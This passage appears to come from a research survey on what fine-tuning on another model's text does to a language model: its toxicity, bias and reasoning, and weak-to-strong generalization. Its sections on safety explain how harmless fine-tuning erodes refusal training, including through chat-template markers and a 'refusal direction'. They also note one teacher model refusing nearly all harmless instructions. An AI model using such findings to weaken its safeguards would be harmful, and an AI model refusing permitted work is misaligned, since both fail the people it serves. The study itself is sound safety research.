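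Mixtral also got worse at judging other models' answers. Shimabucoro and colleagues showed the models pairs of answers and measured how often their preferences matched people's. Mixtral's agreement with people fell by 9.89 points to 57.36%, which is 0.64 of the way from its original score to LLaMA2-7B's 51.9%. Training on its own answers raised agreement by 0.8 points, so the fine-tuning procedure doesn't explain the fall.

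This is a counterexample to the idea that dispositions pass between models more readily than capabilities. A skill moved most of the way to the weak teacher's level, while toxicity and length bore little relation to the teacher's. However, LLaMA2-7B's agreement with people is barely above the 50% expected from guessing, so a judge that had simply got worse would also drift toward its teacher's score. The opposite direction is more informative because damage can't explain an improvement. LLaMA2-7B's agreement with people rose from 51.9% to 56.5% after training on Mixtral's text, a fraction of 0.30. Even so, which answers a judge preferred depended more on its base model than on the training text.

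### Harmless fine-tuning erodes safety training

Shimabucoro and colleagues suggest that their student models became more toxic because they forgot some of their safety training. A good deal of work supports this. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which LLaMA-2-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, when trained on standard instruction data, began to refuse less often within five training steps.

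The clearest evidence that fine-tuning itself can weaken refusals comes from training on human-written text. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on 14,624 everyday instructions with human-written answers from the Dolly dataset, and on the same number of examples from Alpaca, excluding anything related to safety. Every fine-tuned model fulfilled a substantially larger share of 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench test than it had before fine-tuning. The models trained on Dolly can't have inherited this change from a teacher model, because people wrote the answers they were trained on.

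Fraser and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to the same questions. This did far less harm, and one pass over its own Dolly answers even made it a little safer. The damage therefore seems to come from training on text the student wouldn't have written itself, which includes any teacher's text, even that of a weak and well-behaved one. This would explain why Mixtral's toxicity rose by 21 points after training on LLaMA2-7B's text but only 6 after training on its own, even if Mixtral picked up no particular trait from LLaMA2-7B.

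Each training run was repeated with five seeds. Results varied most for Llama-3.2-1B after four passes over Dolly, when it fulfilled between 73% and 82% of unsafe requests, depending on the seed. A researcher who trains each student only once could mistake a difference of that size for an effect of the teacher.

Fine-tuning erodes low toxicity in a similar way. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, trained six small chat models on Dolly, and toxic output increased in five of them. The sixth, Llama-2-7B, showed no credible change. They also tested the base versions of four of these models, which shows how much of the developers' reduction in toxicity the training undid. Gemma-2-2B gave toxic answers 6.6% of the time as a base model, 0.6% as a chat model and 6.0% after the chat model was trained on Dolly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures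 were 7.8%, 4.1% and 7.3%.

The toxicity of the early ChatGPT imitators fell, possibly because they started as base models. They had no safety training to lose, so fine-tuning on ChatGPT's text could only make them more restrained.

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether the loss comes from the teacher. Each teacher was a stronger model from the same family as its student, such as Gemma-2-9B teaching Gemma-2-2B. The students learned from both Dolly's answers and the teacher's token probabilities. The Gemma student fulfilled 16.0% of the SORRY-Bench requests before training and 51.4% afterwards. Training on Dolly's answers without a teacher raised the rate to 53.2%. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the Llama student fulfilled 39.8% after training with a teacher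 but 22.5% after training without one. The loss can evidently occur without a teacher, though a teacher can make it worse.

The format of the training prompts had a large effect. Chat models expect special markers around each speaker's turn. When Budathoki and colleagues removed these markers from the same training data, the Gemma student fulfilled only 19.2% of the requests, even though they still tested it with the markers. They also computed a "refusal direction", the difference between the average internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. In Gemma, training with the markers reduced the separation between the two kinds of prompt along this direction from 369 to 176, while training without them left it at 356. They propose that a chat model associates the markers with refusing, and that training on thousands of marked conversations without refusals weakens that association.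 *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) offers a related explanation, in which harmless fine-tuning disrupts a routing mechanism near the model's output that carries out refusals.

Even if fine-tuning itself erodes a student's refusals, the student may also inherit its teacher's loss of refusals through harmless text when the two models have a common origin. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) sets out to measure this effect.

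### Why refusal and toxicity need separate measurements

A model that stops refusing does not necessarily become toxic. Let *r* be the share of harmful requests it refuses, *t*_refuse the average toxicity of its refusals and *t*_comply that of its other answers. The average toxicity of all its answers is

$$\bar{t} = r \cdot t_{\text{refuse}} + (1 - r) \cdot t_{\text{comply}}$$

Suppose refusals score 0 for toxicity. A hypothetical model that complies with 20% of requests and writes answers with a toxicity of 0.8 would average 0.16, as would one that complies with 64% and writes answers with a toxicity of 0.25. The average doesn't show that the first model refuses far more often, and the refusal rate alone doesn't show how toxic its answers are when it complies.

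Fraser and colleagues scored the toxicity of the models' answers to requests for hate speech. As training on Dolly continued, Mistral-7B's answers became more toxic on average, and its worst answers became much more toxic. Llama-3.2-1B also complied more often, but the average toxicity of its answers hardly changed. When asked for insults to use against a relative over politics, Llama made a bland remark about the economy that scored 0.04, while Mistral listed insults that scored 0.90. Both answers count as compliance on SORRY-Bench. Refusals can also score as toxic, and one that scolded the user for xenophobia scored 0.55.

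The Llama student's remark was harmless partly because it was a poor answer to the request. A strong student that starts to comply may write more effective insults than its weak teacher could, so its toxicity can exceed the teacher's even if the two refuse equally often. This difference in skill may have contributed to Mixtral's overshoot, though nobody has tested it.

### Learning refusals from a teacher's refusals

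Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, trained three students on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. The teacher was stronger than the students and unrelated to them. It gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts, fewer than any student did even before training, but all three students gave unsafe answers more often after training. Gemma-2-2B's rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% and Qwen3-8B's from 5.7% to 8.3%. Llama-3-8B's rise, from 12.5% to 13.9%, was not statistically significant.

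A grader model classed a third of o1-mini's answers as "boundary" cases. In many of these, o1-mini discussed a sensitive subject with care instead of refusing. Removing these answers reduced the harm, and two models gave fewer unsafe answers. A small student may learn from them to engage with the subject without learning the judgement that made the teacher's answers safe. If so, a weak teacher's plain refusals could be better training text than a strong teacher's nuanced answers.

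In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a weak teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, which averages only 27% on four tests of ability. Its developers had rewritten its pretraining corpus for safety. The main student, SmolLM2-1.7B, is the same size but had separate, ordinary pretraining. The researchers trained one copy of the student on general instruction and safety data. They trained another on the same data while also training it to match the teacher's token probabilities on text the teacher had written.

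The copy trained without the teacher complied with 2.6% of harmful requests and averaged 48.0% on the ability tests. The copy trained with the teacher complied with 0.3% and averaged 46.5%. The transfer fraction, measured from the first copy's scores to the teacher's own scores after the same safety training, is about 0.94 for refusals and 0.07 for ability. Both fractions are close to the ideal for installing values, but the starting gap in refusals was under three points, which is too small for the refusal fraction to be reliable.

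The transferred refusals also lacked the resistance to further training that made the teacher valuable. After one more pass of training on school mathematics, harmful compliance rose to 15.5% in the student trained with the teacher and 14.2% in the one trained without it. The teacher's harmful compliance was only 0.8% after the same mathematics training.

On-policy distillation, where the student writes the text, transferred much more of that resistance and kept compliance after the mathematics training to 5.2%. It also let the teacher help a larger, unrelated student, Llama-3-8B, whose compliance after the mathematics training was 11.9% instead of 16.7%. In *SafeSteer* (2026), which also trains on the student's own text, the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the students showed no such tendency.

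### Social bias

Shimabucoro and colleagues measured social bias with BBQ, a set of questions that don't contain enough information to answer. A model that relies on stereotypes gets a positive score, and an unbiased one gets zero. Averaged over six categories, including age and nationality, Mixtral's score fell from 11.4 to 7.3 after training on text from LLaMA2-7B, which scored 6.9. Training Mixtral on its own text instead raised its score to 12.7. Taken alone, these scores suggest that Mixtral almost completely inherited its weak teacher's level of bias.

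The other pairings weaken this interpretation. Overall bias fell in all four cases where a student trained on another model's text. LLaMA2-7B became less biased even though its teacher, Mixtral, was more biased than it was. Bias in individual categories sometimes rose. LLaMA2-13B's disability score increased from 7.7 to 13.9 after training on text from LLaMA2-7B, which scored only 5.7.

Comparing the two versions of LLaMA2-13B suggests that the teacher had a slight effect. The model scored 9.2 with LLaMA2-7B as its teacher and 10.5 with the more biased Mixtral, and the difference is in the expected direction in five of the six categories. On StereoSet, a second test of bias, the two versions differ in the same direction as their teachers for race and religion but in the opposite direction for profession, while the teachers are tied on gender. This is only weak evidence, because there was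 one training run for each teacher.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B write deliberately biased biographies, mixed these with real ones in proportions of up to 50%, and fine-tuned the same model on the mixture. The model became better at identifying men's professions from their biographies and worse at identifying women's. It also recommended higher salaries for both men and women, with a larger increase for men. The salary gap widened over repeated rounds of writing and training.

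GPT-4o-mini responded to a similar procedure in the opposite way, recommending lower salaries for men and higher salaries for women. Li and colleagues suspect that its earlier alignment training caused this. Llama's accuracy on women's biographies fell even though it wrote more biographies of women than of men for most professions when the prompts didn't mention gender. The training text seems to have amplified leanings that each model already had. Because teacher and student were the same model, the experiment can't show whether one model's bias would pass to another.

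Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B on their own and each other's instruction data, with three seeds each. They scored the models on 32 cognitive biases. Most were errors of judgement, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number, but the set also included stereotyping and favouring one's own group. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. This suggests that bias is unlikely to transfer through ordinary text, whether the teacher is weak or strong.

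### Selecting the teacher's answers

Passive training on a teacher's text has erratic effects, so a developer can instead choose which answers the student sees. Shimabucoro and colleagues call this "active inheritance". To reduce toxicity, they had LLaMA2-7B write ten continuations for each of about 51,000 text openings, a fifth of them toxic. An automatic scorer rated the continuations, and the student trained only on the least toxic one for each opening. A control student trained on continuations picked at random.

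Mixtral's toxicity score fell from 65.2 to 43.2 when it was fine-tuned on selected text from the weaker LLaMA2-7B, and rose to 70.3 when it was fine-tuned on randomly chosen text. LLaMA2-7B wrote both sets in response to the same openings, so the 27-point difference comes from the selection. With the selected text, Mixtral ended far less toxic than LLaMA2-7B, which scored 71.7, but its benchmark average dropped from 70.2 to 67.5. LLaMA2-7B's toxicity score fell to 50.7 when it was fine-tuned on its own selected continuations. When the text was selected from the answers of five different models, both students scored about 42.5.

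Selecting for length made little difference. Mixtral's answers reached 313 tokens after training on LLaMA2-7B's longest answers and 290 after training on randomly chosen ones, which again suggests that training on another model's text lengthens answers even without selection. A stronger source of text also didn't help much with variety of vocabulary. LLaMA2-7B scored 72.9 after training on the most varied of its own answers and 72.7 after training on those of Command-R+, a model with 103 billion parameters.

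Developers can also select for refusals. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) added 50 or 100 safety examples to ordinary fine-tuning data for four models. Choosing the examples by the behaviour they showed reduced harmful output more than choosing them at random, and outright refusals worked particularly well. Selecting for low toxicity may partly select for refusals too. After training on selected text, one of Shimabucoro and colleagues' students responded to an abusive prompt by saying that it could not produce profanity or insults.

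The toxicity result probably overstates how well the method works, because the training and test openings came from the same collection and the same scorer both selected the answers and graded the student. Toxicity still has the best evidence of true inheritance of the three traits, since only the choice of answers differed between the two versions of Mixtral. Mixtral inherited the toxicity of the particular answers it trained on, not the general character of the model that wrote them.

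## What another model's text does to a strong model's reasoning

After Mixtral was trained on LLaMA2-7B's text, its science score fell more than halfway to LLaMA2-7B's own. A strong student may pick up its weak teacher's lack of skill, in which case every weak teacher would do this harm. Or the new text may disrupt the way the student reasons, in which case a strong teacher could do similar harm and a developer might be able to prevent the disruption. In May 2026, Prasanna, Xu and colleagues compared these and other explanations in *Why Does Off-Model SFT Degrade Capabilities?*, and de la Fuente and Conmy later built on that work.

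### Chat answers that damage mathematics

Prasanna and colleagues fine-tuned students on each teacher's answers to prompts from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The students included Qwen3 models with 4, 30 and 235 billion parameters, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1. The teachers ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the experiments include teachers both weaker and stronger than their students. Llama-3.1-8B is a weak teacher for the Qwen students because it is poor at mathematics, and it is unrelated to them. It is a smaller model from the same family as Llama-3.3-70B.

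The team trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each of the model's large parameter matrices *W* unchanged and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, *B* might be 4,096 by 16 and *A* 16 by 4,096. Training then adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The correction can change the layer's output in only 16 directions, so it may change the model's behavior without overwriting much of what the model has stored.

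Each student then attempted 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as a word limit, and MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions. MATH-500 contains competition mathematics, and the fourth set contains harder olympiad problems. The students mostly kept their scores on IFEval and MMLU. On the two mathematics sets some students did much worse, although the size of the loss varied greatly between pairs. (With 200 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 points, so small differences mean little.)

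The training text contained almost no mathematics. Removing the few simple problems in Alpaca made no difference, so the students had not learned bad mathematics from worked examples.

The benchmarks differ in how much a model has to write. An MMLU answer is a single token, while a competition problem usually takes a long chain of steps. Within MATH-500, scores fell more on the harder levels. A slight loss of reliability at each step would produce this pattern. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 30 steps without error 74% of the time, but only 40% of the time if its per-step accuracy drops to 97%.

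### Imitating a less able teacher

A student might infer a weak teacher's general ability from its chat answers, and then write everything at that level, including mathematics. The student would then get worse at mathematics even if the chat answers contained no mathematical mistakes.

However, the Qwen students also got worse at mathematics after training on text from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both stronger models. Prasanna and colleagues fitted a line relating each student's decline to the gap between its score and its teacher's. The line predicted no decline only when the teacher scored 0.13 higher (13 percentage points if the scores are proportions correct), and a substantial decline when the two scored the same.

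Weaker teachers tended to do more damage, but most of that trend came from the Llama models, which are bad at mathematics and whose text tends to harm other models. Without them, the correlation fell to 0.389, which means that differences in ability account for about 15% of the variation in the loss. Llama text might be harmful because Llama is weak or because its text is written so differently from Qwen text, and these data can't show which. The team concludes only that imitation of a less able teacher doesn't completely explain the loss, which leaves open that it explains part of it.

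### Surprising text

The decline in reasoning might instead come from text to which the student assigns very low probability, because such text causes larger and more erratic changes to its parameters. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, measures how improbable a text is to the student. A perplexity of 10 means the student is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

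Across the pairs, perplexity correlated only weakly with the damage. The team also trained students on lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher. The lists had a higher perplexity than the chat answers but caused much less damage.

This is good evidence against perplexity as the cause, but it doesn't rule out the distance between teacher and student. Part of the loss on a teacher's text comes from the teacher's own randomness, which no training can remove. If a teacher picks uniformly from the 900 three-digit numbers, a perfect copy of it still has a loss of 6.8 per number. Number lists can therefore have a high perplexity even when the two models' predictions are close.

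De la Fuente and Conmy found a closer link between improbable text and damage when they extended their comparison of rewritten answers to more teachers. The less probable the text was under the student model, the more the student's score fell after training on it. The student, Qwen3.5-4B, began with 73–74% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. It scored 67–69% after training on its own rewrites or those of the larger Qwen3.6-27B, and 57–60% after training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's much greater ability did not prevent the larger drop. However, the teachers whose text was more probable were also Qwen models, so the comparison can't show whether probability or model family mattered.

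They also traced the damage to particular tokens. Training Qwen3-32B on text from Claude Opus, a stronger and unrelated teacher, lowered its GPQA score from about 70% to 48%. When they left the 5% of tokens most surprising to the student out of the loss, it scored 63%. The same change helped less when they trained all the parameters instead of using LoRA, raising the score from 50.5% to 56.6%. Within a teacher's written reasoning, much of the harm seems to come from the most surprising tokens, although surprise is a poor guide to harm when comparing number lists with chat.

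### Noise in the weights

Fine-tuning might also act like random noise added to the parameters, leaving the student a little worse at everything. Prasanna and colleagues tested this by training one student on an equal mix of its own answers and the teacher's. The system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, contained the label "mode A" for the student's answers and "mode B" for the teacher's.

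They then gave the student benchmark problems under each label. It did worse under mode B but kept its original ability under mode A. Both tests used the same parameters, so the training had not destroyed the student's ability to do mathematics, and the label determined whether the student used it.

Changing the label in the prompt can restore the student's performance, so a positive transfer fraction from a weak teacher does not necessarily mean the student has lost skill for good.

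### An unfamiliar way of reasoning

Prasanna and colleagues favour the explanation that training on another model's text teaches the student a reasoning style in which it reasons badly. By "reasoning style" they mean a model's habits in working through a problem, including its phrases, the order of its steps and how it checks its work. Qwen models, for example, write mathematics in LaTeX (a notation for typesetting formulas) and use headings and lists even in ordinary chat, but they stopped doing so after training on Llama-3.1-8B's answers. Qwen had learned to solve problems in its own style through reinforcement learning, so it had little practice at solving them in Llama's.

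On this account, the student picks up the teacher's style and becomes less skilled because its skill depended on its old style. The student need not inherit the teacher's weaknesses for this to happen, so even a very capable teacher can do harm.

The team regards recovery after a little more training as its strongest evidence. They took students damaged by Llama-3.1-8B's text and trained them on generic chat answers that the same students had written before the damage. These answers didn't come from the benchmarks, and usually only a small number of them was needed to restore performance quickly. A few chat answers can't teach a model olympiad mathematics, so the skill must have survived. (Developers can also mix such answers into the original training, a remedy called replay.)

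A second test used prefilling, in which the researcher supplies the opening of an answer and the model continues it. The damaged Qwen models improved when the opening came from the original Qwen. Such an opening gives away part of the solution, so the team gave the same openings to Llama models as a control. The Llama models improved much more slowly, which suggests that the openings also returned the damaged Qwen models to a familiar style.

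Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B can either reason at length in writing before their final answer or answer directly. The team also trained these models on off-model answers with the reasoning switched off, then switched it on for the tests. These students lost less than students whose reasoning the training had affected, as the explanation predicts. The number lists also fit the explanation, because continuing a list involves no written reasoning for a student to imitate.

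The last piece of evidence comes from inoculation prompting, which requests an unwanted behaviour during training and removes the request afterwards. The team placed ten of Llama-3.1-8B's chat answers in the prompt while training on more of them. The student could then predict the teacher's style from the prompt, which reduced the pressure to change its default style. This gave some protection to Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, but less to Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-4B. Using ten answers by Qwen3-30B instead, as a control, never helped.

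### Evidence against the style explanation

When the team trained all the parameters instead of using LoRA, the Qwen students again fully recovered their lost ability with their own text, but Llama-3.3-70B did not. It also lost ability under both labels in the two-mode experiment. The team suggests that Llama-3.3-70B may struggle to tell its own text from Llama-3.1-8B's, but this wouldn't explain why the problem appeared only with full training. Reinforcement learning didn't consistently restore ability either.

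Another test gave a damaged Qwen3-30B up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. With a chance *p* of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it within 64 attempts. If training had only made good solutions less frequent, the gap between the damaged and original models should have almost disappeared over 64 attempts. The gap narrowed but did not close, so the damaged model's chance of success on some problems must have become extremely small.

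The pirate-speech experiment is hard to reconcile with the explanation that an unfamiliar style causes the losses. The team told students to answer in pirate speech, then trained them on those answers without the instruction. The students lost little or nothing except on IFEval, which penalises departures from a requested form. The explanation can still hold if "style" means the steps and checks of an argument, since a student writing like a pirate may still reason in its usual way. But then the loss of LaTeX and headings is only a sign of the harmful change, and nobody has shown exactly which habits matter.

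De la Fuente and Conmy found that fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on off-model text lowered its GPQA score more than fine-tuning it on its own text did, but they found no clear difference on 400 questions from MMLU or 400 from MATH. On MATH, the students lost some ability whoever had written the text. These findings agree with Prasanna and colleagues' on MMLU but not on MATH.

A score can also fall partly because the model doesn't give a final answer. After full-parameter fine-tuning on Claude Opus's text, Qwen3-32B gave a final answer in only about 71% of its GPQA attempts, compared with about 98% before. A longer limit didn't help, because the fine-tuned model usually answered quickly or not at all. It also scored below the original model on the questions it finished, so missing answers explain only part of the drop.

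Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that a lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, substantially reduces the loss of general ability after training on a specialised subject. A large loss in one experiment may therefore be due to a high learning rate as well as the teacher's style.

Leaving out the reasoning isn't always safe either. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on chemistry questions without any reasoning in the training answers. The student got better at the chemistry questions but quickly stopped producing valid reasoning. Prasanna and colleagues switched reasoning off through the model's own setting during training, so the student may have learned to associate the short answers only with that mode.

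### Theories of capability loss

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes that how much a model forgets depends on how far fine-tuning moves its predictions on the new task from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. This could explain why the author of the training text matters. Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the original model because it trains on text the model itself writes, while SFT can end up much further away because it trains on another writer's text.

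On this theory, off-model text should do more harm than on-model text even when both are correct. This fits the ranking of de la Fuente and Conmy's teachers by how much they damaged their student. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* also supports the theory. It found that fine-tuning on the model's own text, with either rewards or supervision as the training signal, transferred gains in mathematics to other subjects better than SFT on other text did. But distance from the model's usual output doesn't alone explain why chat training harmed mathematics but not MMLU, or why pirate speech, which is also far from that output, did little harm.

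Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, look for the cause inside the network. A model represents many more features, such as topics or grammatical properties, than its activations have dimensions. It therefore has to give features overlapping directions. If *h* is the activation, *a*ᵢ the strength of feature *i* and *f*ᵢ its direction (a vector of length 1), reading out the feature gives

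$$f_i^\top h = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\, f_i^\top f_j$$

The total interference from other features stays small after pretraining because the data are so varied that any two features rarely occur together, and their directions are almost perpendicular. In narrow fine-tuning data, some features constantly appear together, so the model can save space by merging them into one direction.

If two perpendicular features of equal strength merge, an input containing only the first produces half of each. The second feature can then push the model toward a wrong token that depends on it, if the correct token was only narrowly ahead.

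The theory predicts that training on a narrow subject will damage unrelated abilities and that more varied training data will help. It doesn't explain why two teachers answering the same prompts would do different amounts of damage. Alpaca's prompts are varied, and merged features don't readily explain why a student keeps its ability under one label and loses it under another. The theory may be right about narrow training, but Prasanna and colleagues' results seem to need an explanation more specific to the training text's author.

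### Benchmark losses after training on weak answers

Weak teachers can also be associated with losses when the training involves little written reasoning. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) compares a new method with a baseline in which strong students are trained directly on weak models' answers. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct taught Llama3-8B-Instruct, so each teacher was a smaller model from its student's family. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a general instruction dataset.

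| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen 7B before | Qwen 7B after | Llama 8B before | Llama 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | Simpler school science | 81.3 | 76.0 | 81.4 | 75.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 52.8 | 50.0 | 53.0 | 50.5 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 50.2 | 47.1 | 46.8 | 44.3 |
| MMLU | Knowledge across many subjects | 71.8 | 67.6 | 63.8 | 59.1 |
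| MathQA | Multiple-choice mathematics | 40.7 | 38.1 | 42.0 | 39.2 |
| HellaSwag | Everyday common sense | 62.0 | 61.4 | 57.7 | 54.0 |
| GSM8K | Written school mathematics | 80.4 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 71.1 |

Both students' scores fell on all seven benchmarks. Something besides an unfamiliar reasoning style must have contributed. If style were the only cause, scores should have fallen far more on GSM8K than on the other six benchmarks, which don't usually require written reasoning. But ARC-Easy scores fell slightly more than GSM8K scores, and MMLU scores fell by more than four points in both students. Something besides reasoning style probably also contributed to Mixtral's lower score on ARC-Challenge.

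The students' chat answers also got worse on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's and the win rate is adjusted for length. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate fell from 32.3% to 17.8% after training on its teacher's answers, while the teacher scored 13.8%, giving a transfer fraction of 0.78. Llama3-8B's fell from 28.1% to 13.7%, below its teacher's 20.2%, for a transfer fraction of 1.8. Imitation of the teacher's ability therefore can't fully explain the Llama student's decline either.

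The experiment didn't include students trained on their own answers, but it did include a comparison with other text from models of the same weak size. The new method uses contrastive decoding, which favours tokens that preference training made more probable in the weak model. Students fine-tuned on the resulting text lost much less. Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score rose by 0.3 points, and its GSM8K score fell by 1.3 points instead of 5.2. So SFT itself didn't cause the large loss, and text from a weak model doesn't have to cause one. The comparison doesn't show whether the improved text helped because it had fewer errors or because it was closer to what the student would have written.

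### Separating the teacher's manner from its skill

If the style explanation is right, a student could learn from a teacher's skill when the text keeps the student's own style. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* tests this with competition programming. The main student was Qwen3-8B, and the teacher was GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model with a different base. The student trained on 80,000 examples for up to nine epochs.

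In the new method, the two models write each training solution together. The student supplies phrases that carry tone or link one step to the next, such as "wait" or "okay, let's see", and the teacher supplies the steps that solve the problem. Each model writes up to 20 tokens at a time. A small classifier then finds where the text changes from one type to the other and removes everything after that point, and the other model continues from there. When the reasoning is complete, the student writes the final answer. GPT-OSS-120B wrote about 78% of the tokens.

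The first two benchmarks in the table below test programming, and GPQA-Diamond is a hard subset of GPQA.

| Who wrote the training text | LiveCodeBench-V5 | OJBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.1 | 18.8 | 60.2 |
| Teacher wrote everything | 41.3 | 8.7 | 55.8 |
| Teacher wrote the reasoning, student the answer | 47.9 | 12.5 | 54.3 |
| Student wrote the reasoning, teacher the answer | 35.3 | 14.0 | 60.4 |
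| Both wrote the reasoning, student the answer | 62.9 | 25.4 | 59.3 |

Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on text written entirely by a stronger teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, cut the student's OJBench score by more than half. When the student wrote the linking phrases and the teacher still wrote most of the problem-solving steps, the student improved on both programming tests. The student could therefore use the teacher's skill when the text kept more of the student's own style.

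In the GPQA column, the teacher's reasoning harmed the student but its final answers did not, which agrees with Prasanna and colleagues' test of training only on final answers. But on LiveCodeBench-V5, the student did worst when trained on its own reasoning paired with the teacher's final answers. In programming, the final answer contains the program itself, so an unfamiliar way of writing answers may be enough to cause damage.

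The comparison probably makes the joint method look somewhat better than it is. With solutions limited to 40,000 tokens, the jointly written text scored 11 points higher on OJBench than GPT-OSS-120B's own text, which needed more tokens to finish. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better solutions rather than familiar phrases. Qwen3-8B's OJBench score also fell, to 14.2, when it was trained on solutions it had written itself after seeing the teacher's reference answer. The more capable Qwen3-30B-A3B gained modestly from the teacher's unmodified text, so the harm isn't universal.

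The same mismatch appears in models trained to operate websites. *Weasel* (2026) found that training on another model's reasoning could be unstable and sometimes left the student worse than before. To fix this, it kept the expert's actions but had the student write its own reason for each one.

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* that a weak teacher with a useful manner can improve a stronger student, as we would expect if manner can be passed on separately from skill. The teachers were smaller Qwen2.5 models that had been trained with reinforcement learning to encourage long reasoning. The student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had not yet had this training.

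The student scored 60.2% on MATH before training, and a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters scored 59.0%. After training on all of this teacher's solutions, the student scored 71.2%. Training only on solutions with correct final answers raised its score to 79.0%, close to the 80.2% it reached through reinforcement learning. Even training on solutions with wrong final answers raised its score to 70.2%, so the student must have learned something other than correct answers from them.

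A larger teacher without the training in reasoning, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, was less useful, and its text brought the same student to 67.2%. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that just 10 examples with corrupted content substantially improved a model's reasoning. It also cites other researchers who argue that SFT can teach new abilities, so a change of manner may not account for every gain.

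Some of Yuan and colleagues' gains may come from the student giving more of its answers in a usable form. Before training, it scored 14.1% on GPQA, where random guessing would score about 25%, so it must often have failed to do this. After training on the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher's solutions, it scored 31.8%.

Unfiltered solutions from a very weak teacher, a 0.5-billion-parameter model that scored 32.2% on MATH, still lowered the student's score from 60.2% to 52.0%, a transfer fraction of 0.29. Training on only the teacher's correct solutions raised the student's score to 69.2%. The filter must have removed much of what made the text harmful, which suggests that the teacher's mistakes mattered as well as its style. Unlike the chat answers in Prasanna and colleagues' experiments, the unfiltered solutions gave the student direct examples of incorrect mathematics.

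## How a strong model can outperform the weak model that labels its data

Yuan and colleagues' student performed much better than the smaller model whose solutions it had learned from. Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, had reported a similar result in December 2023 with much shorter training signals, and called it weak-to-strong generalization. They were concerned that people will one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. To study this in advance, they had a small model stand in for the people and a large one for the more capable model.

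### Three models and three tasks

The experiments used the three models that PGR compares. Burns and colleagues trained the weak teacher on one half of each dataset, then trained the strong student on the teacher's labels for the other half, including the mistakes. All were base models from the GPT-4 family. They shared an architecture and pretraining data but not a checkpoint, and the largest had used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

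| Task | What the teacher supplied for each item | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | The probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes | Above 0.2 even for very wide gaps, often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | One move | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, sometimes above 0.4 when the gap was small |
| Reward modelling | The probability that a person would prefer one chatbot answer to another | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |

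Almost every student beat its teacher. Performance gap recovered (PGR) rose with student size on the language datasets but fell on chess. The result was weakest for reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train assistants. Developers use a reward model's predictions of human preference as the score in later reinforcement learning.

Four of the language datasets test moral judgement, such as whether an excuse is valid. Burns and colleagues replaced the dataset names with numbers in their results, so readers can't tell how well performance recovered on moral judgement in particular. Recognising a bad excuse is also a skill that a model can have without behaving well.

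The chess results show why PGR should be reported alongside the student's score before fine-tuning. The base models had seen chess games in pretraining and could already solve some puzzles. Some students with much weaker teachers did worse than they had before fine-tuning, even when they beat the teacher.

### Copying the teacher's errors

The training objective rewards a student for matching the teacher's labels, right or wrong. Suppose the teacher labels a share *a* of yes-or-no questions correctly. On new questions, the student agrees with the teacher on a share *c* of those the teacher gets right and a share *e* of those it gets wrong. The student is right when it agrees with a correct teacher or disagrees with a mistaken one, so

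$$\text{student accuracy} = a\,c + (1-a)(1-e)$$

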